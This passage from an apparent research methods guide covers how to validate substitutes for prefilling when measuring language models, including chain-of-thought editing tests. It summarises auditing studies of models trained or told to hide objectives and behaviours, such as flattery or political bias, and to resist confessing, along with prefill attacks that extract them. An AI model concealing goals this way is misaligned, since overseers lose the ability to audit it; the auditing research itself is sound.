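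Researchers need control over the reasoning tokens to cut native reasoning at a chosen sentence, plant a mistake in it, resample from the middle or move it to another prompt. Outside researchers can now run these tests only on open-weight models. A developer can run them on its own models before or after release, but others have to rely on what it publishes.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four open-weight models. They left out proprietary models because their APIs don't support the method. Even when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models usually detected edits only slightly more often than chance, and they often missed the deletion of the second half of it. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. A model noticing the edit is therefore unlikely to make an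 editing test on these models fail.

Napa and colleagues expect the proprietary models they couldn't test to be the best at noticing edits to their reasoning, and Opus 4.5's better-than-chance detection of inserted reasoning is consistent with this. A truncation result from an open-weight model may therefore not hold for a leading commercial model, which may depend on its reasoning to a different degree and may react to the edit itself.

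## Testing a substitute against direct prefilling

An experimenter can measure how much a substitute's results differ from those of direct prefilling by running both on a model that accepts prefills. It is harder to tell whether the difference would be the same on the model under study, which usually rejects prefills.

### Choosing reference models

Experimenters get the most information from open-weight models on their own server, because they can calculate the probability of each answer instead of estimating it from samples. They can also place a stem after the model's reasoning, which helps to imitate a target model that always reasons.

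Hosted models with a prefix flag, such as Mistral's and DeepSeek's, can be prefilled without special hardware. Their prefilled replies still need to be read, because in one of Mistral's role-play examples a short prefix sometimes made the model write whole dialogues instead of one reply.

Older commercial models are likely to resemble their developer's newer ones more closely. Anthropic's options are Haiku 4.5, which Ahlqvist and colleagues used for their prefill-dependent audits, and Opus 4.5 until it retires in January. Because both will be retired, it makes sense to run them first and save every request and reply.

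Several reference models are much better than one, since a single model can't show how much the departure varies.

### Running the comparison

1. Fix the target quantity, the items and the rule for reading answers. Use some items to choose the wording of the instruction or schema, and keep the rest for the comparison.
2. Run every item without a prefix, with direct prefilling, with direct prefilling a second time, and with each substitute. For an instructed prefix, also run direct prefilling with the instruction left in the prompt.
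3. Keep the hardware, software, sampling settings and reasoning setting the same. On a hosted model, alternate the methods so that a silent update affects all of them equally.
4. Read some raw replies from each condition before calculating anything.

The run without a prefix shows whether the test can detect a poor substitute. If the model gives the same answers with and without the prefix, almost any substitute will appear to work.

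The second prefilled run shows how much two runs of the same method differ. Such differences can matter even without sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open-weight models give each whole number when asked for a random one. Running identical weights and prompts on two machines that round numbers differently changed the most probable answer in 140 of 3,715 conditions. Comparing prefilling on one server with a substitute on another would include such changes.

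Prefilling a request that still includes the instruction separates two sources of error. For any single prompt, this produces the same distribution of replies as filtering the instructed replies, without discarding any. The difference between prefilling with and without the instruction is therefore the effect of the instruction. If the filtered replies differ from those prefilled with the instruction, the likely causes are hidden reasoning, a different split into tokens, or a bug.

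Rejection sampling offers another check on the pipeline, since it should match direct prefilling for a common opening when the model doesn't reason first.

### Compliance, agreement and distance

**Compliance** should be measured by both the compliance rate and the share of replies that contain a usable answer, which can be low even with direct prefilling.

In Ansari's study, Mistral-7B-Instruct followed the prefix "Answer: " with a plausible first digit but almost never stopped after the number. Complete, valid answers had a total probability below 0.01%, so prefilling gave no usable reference for that model. Ansari had decided before the analysis to exclude from the main comparisons any condition in which valid answers had a total probability below 10%.

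A prefix can also determine whether a measurement is usable. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports a check on 90 items with Gemma3-4B, in which prefilling "The answer is" raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers from 0.00000003 to 0.595. Without the prefix, a ratio of the two probabilities would have described almost none of what the model was likely to write next.

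**Item-level agreement** is the share of items on which two methods give the same answer, or the same most common answer if there are several replies per item. Methods with equal totals can still disagree on individual items, since two methods could each choose X on 41 of 100 items without choosing it on any of the same ones. The baseline for comparison is the agreement between the two prefilled runs. If the prefilled runs agree on 90% of items and the substitute agrees with prefilling on 86%, changing the method accounts for only about four points of disagreement.

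**Total variation distance** compares whole distributions. If direct prefilling gives answer a the probability P(a) and the substitute gives it Q(a), the distance is

TV = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over every possible answer

The total variation distance between two answer distributions runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no answer in common. If prefilling gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and the substitute gives 0.10, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, the distance is ½ × (0 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.15. This means 15% of the probability has moved to different answers. "No usable answer" should count as an answer, or failures won't affect the distance.

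The experimenter should calculate the distance for each item and then average the distances, because opposite errors on different items can cancel in pooled totals. Sampling also raises the estimate, since random differences never count as negative. Two samples of 100 replies, both drawn from the first distribution above, would have an expected distance of about 0.08. With 1,000 replies each, this falls to about 0.03. The distance between the two prefilled runs estimates how much distance sampling alone produces.

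A summary statistic can be nearly equal for two distributions that are far apart. Ansari asked models to choose a random number from 1 to 30 and reply with only the number, then ran the same request with "Answer: " prefilled. Qwen3-1.7B chose 12 with probability 0.81 in the first case and 15 with probability 0.99 in the second, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.80. Yet their distances from a uniform distribution were similar (0.92 and 0.96), and a researcher who measured only how random the answers were would have concluded that the methods agreed.

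### A biased level and a nearly intact contrast

Experiments often compare two conditions, such as two wordings of a question. A substitute may give the wrong rate in each condition and still give the right difference between them. In this invented example, the experimenter collects 1,000 replies per prompt with each method and counts how often the model chooses answer X.

| Method | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap |
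|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prefilling | 41% | 29% | 12 points |
| Instructed prefix | 33% | 22% | 11 points |
| Difference | −8 points | −7 points | −1 point |

The instructed prefix understates the rate by 7 or 8 points. Sampling error is only about 4 points either way, so this is a real bias, and 33% would be a poor estimate of the prefilled rate. The gap between the prompts is almost unchanged, and prompt A still makes X more common.

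However, the evidence that the gap holds is weaker than it looks in the table. The one-point change in the gap is calculated from four estimated percentages. If all the replies are independent, its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 5, so the instructed prefix could be losing half of the real gap. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about eight times as many replies, though comparing the methods item by item may require fewer.

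The experimenter should decide in advance which scale to use and how large a loss would matter, say 3 percentage points, and report that the contrast holds only if the whole interval is within that margin. The choice of scale can change the result. Here, the gap is slightly smaller with the instruction than with prefilling in percentage points, but larger in odds, since the odds of X are 1.70 times as high under prompt A with prefilling and 1.75 times as high with the instruction.

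### Comparisons on the same items

Besides the multiple-choice comparison described earlier, the most useful recent evidence comes from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The prompt contains a multiple-choice question, including the instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would get the question right after seeing only a short note. The allowed forecasts are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

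The researchers first read the probabilities of these five numbers at the start of the reply. Three Qwen3 models would have answered the quoted question instead of giving a number, so the next token was nearly always a letter on the passages where the researchers checked it. The five numbers had tiny probabilities, but rescaling them still produced a forecast for every item. The researchers then prefilled "Out of 100 such readers, about " and read the probabilities again.

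Forecasts are scored by AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a question the reader got right above one the reader got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. Over 240 passages, the prefill raised the average AUC of the Qwen3 models from 0.493 to 0.615 and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.523 to 0.604. The table compares the prefilled stem with several methods that use no prefill, averaged over all four models.

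| Method without a prefill | AUC lost compared with the prefilled stem |
|---|---|
| Read the start of the reply to the original prompt | 0.11 |
| Take the number from the model's own written reply | 0.08 |
| Delete the quoted question's answer instruction | 0.05 |
| Use a rewritten prompt that ends with an explicit output format | 0.03 (possibly zero) |

Deleting the instruction made the Qwen3 models comply almost perfectly, with the five numbers receiving over 99.9% of the probability on a typical item. The forecasts were still worse than with the stem. The written replies also lost detail, as Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. The rewritten prompt did best, so a careful prompt can sometimes recover most of what a prefill provides.

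Prefilling is a limited reference here too, because the prefilled forecasts had a slightly worse Brier score (the mean squared error of probability forecasts) than always guessing 50%.

A substitute often changes several things at once, and an intermediate condition can separate their effects. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser et al., 2026) compared two ways of having eleven models rate emotions in pictures of faces. When the models wrote a list of ratings, their average agreement with a human expert was 0.425, below the 0.468 between two experts. Asking about one emotion at a time and reading the probability of "yes" raised the models' agreement to 0.553. About half the gain came from the separate questions and half from reading probabilities. An experimenter who replaces a prefilled stem with a schema and written answers should test each change separately.

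The best method also depends on the task, so the validation items should come from the same kind of task as the main experiment. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that a generic answer prefix did not change Llama-3.1 models' accuracy on open-ended factual questions, although such prefixes had raised average scores on multiple-choice tests.

### Does the bias carry over to another model?

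The evidence gives good reason to doubt that a reference model and a newer model respond in the same way to a change of method. If an instructed prefix gives a rate 8 points too low on the reference model, adding 8 points to the newer model's result may therefore not correct it.

In Ansari's results, an instruction closely matched prefilling on one Qwen3 model but not on a smaller one. On Qwen3-8B, the instruction alone and the prefilled stem both produced 17 as the favourite number, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96, so the distance between the two distributions was at most 0.04. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same prompt, the distance was at least 0.80. Testing the instruction only on the larger model would not have revealed its failure on the smaller one.

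*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) found a similar spread when it compared models' written ratings with their most probable answers. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer on 95–99% of items, depending on the question, while an OLMo model did so on as few as 58%. Agreement varied more between models than between questions. Small differences in how the two runs tokenized the prompt may explain some of the mismatch.

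Models differ in at least three ways that could change the bias:

- **Training on instructions.** Ansari compared 15 models before and after this training, and it made the number choices less random in every case. But it raised the probability of 17 from 3% to almost 100% in one Gemma model and cut it from 18% to 0.04% in Qwen3-1.7B. The model before training was a poor guide to the model afterwards, so an older release may be a poor guide to its successor.
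- **Hidden reasoning.** A reference model with reasoning off follows an instruction directly, while a newer model may think about the instruction first. An open-weight model that reasons before a prefilled stem is a closer match, but its reasoning may still be very different.
- **Prefill awareness.** When inserted text opposed a model's preference, the odds that the model would abandon the text's position rose by a factor of between 6.5 and 32.4, depending on the model, in the tests by Wang and colleagues. A past-turn insertion that works like a prefill on one model may therefore provoke many more reversals on another.

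In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave models a hidden objective, told them to keep it secret, then questioned them about it. GPT-4.1 didn't allow direct prefilling, so the researchers inserted an admission as an earlier assistant turn. To see how much weaker this was than a prefill, they tried both on Claude Sonnet 4.

Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details without any inserted text, up to 71% after the inserted turn and 100% with direct prefilling. GPT-4.1 revealed none, with or without the inserted turn. The Claude results can't fill in GPT-4.1's missing figure for direct prefilling, because adding Sonnet 4's 29-point gap between the inserted turn and direct prefilling would predict 29%, while dividing by 0.71 would predict 0%. The researchers warn that the result may not generalise, because Claude was already more willing to disclose its objective.

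Testing several reference models makes it possible to estimate how much the bias varies between models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bias of an instructed prefix is −8, −3, −11 and +1 points on four models. The average is about −5, but a standard 95% prediction interval for a fifth model runs from about −24 to +14. Subtracting the average would make the fifth model's result look more precise than it is. It is safer to report the uncorrected result with all four biases beside it.

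Results on the target model can also show that the validation doesn't apply to it, for example if an instructed prefix and a schema differ by 3 to 6 points on every reference model but by 20 on the target. If reasoning can be turned off on the target, an experimenter can use rejection sampling to get a reference from the target itself for openings that occur often enough.

### What auditors lose without a prefilling tool

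*AuditBench* measures how much prefilling helps in discovering a behaviour, rather than in estimating a known quantity. Its 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a target and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if another model judges that one of them describes the hidden behaviour. The agent ran 16 times per target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

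| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a simple tool for prefilling, writing the user's turn or continuing plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat plus scaffolded writing of the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded text continuation | 58.0% |

In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the tool returns all the replies at once. For prefilling, each input contains a system prompt, a question and the start of the reply.

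Losing the simple prefilling tool would not have measurably lowered this agent's performance. Agents often used it to prefill words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Losing the scaffolded tool would have lowered performance by 16 points, but the study had no scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so some of that difference could come from sending many varied questions at once. The loss from removing prefilling itself could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 points in this setting.

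The average also hides large differences between targets. One group of models had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation from documents describing that behaviour. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling. On models that learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession, no tool helped by more than 2.1 points.

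The targets' training against confessing included prefilled attempts to elicit a confession, so prefilling might work better on a model trained without them. The two scaffolded tools that outperformed prefilling also need access that hosted chat APIs don't provide, so they can't replace it on a closed model. The chat-only agent could already ask a target to begin with certain words, but the study didn't test instructed prefixes, schemas or past-turn insertion as separate tools.

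### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the measurement and to judge how the method affected it:

- **The exact request.** Include the system prompt, every message, any schema or tool definition, and the prefix with its final characters visible. Print the request as it left the experimenter's computer, after any library had changed it. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus refused to choose between fixed options in 74 of 720 requests sent without a system prompt. Adding one written for an agent ended the refusals but also changed the answers.
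- **The model version, host, API version and dates.** A model can change under the same name, so repeating one condition at the end is a useful check. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* did this after eight days and got 127 of 720 in one run and 150 of 717 in the other. Sampling error could explain the difference, but samples of this size could also miss a change of several points.
- **The reasoning setting.** Give the setting requested and the reasoning tokens actually used.
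- **Compliance.** Report it for each model and condition, with the rule for deciding whether a reply complied.
- **Discarded replies.** Give the number and reason for each group, such as refusals, preambles and replies that reached the length limit. Publish their text where possible, and give bounds on the result that include them.
- **Sample size.** Report the number of items and the number of replies per item separately. A hundred replies to each of ten questions is a sample of only ten questions. To get an interval that reflects this, resample whole items, keeping each item's results from both methods together, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues did.
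- **The validation.** Name the reference models and give the compliance, agreement, distance and contrast for each, including the models on which the substitute failed.
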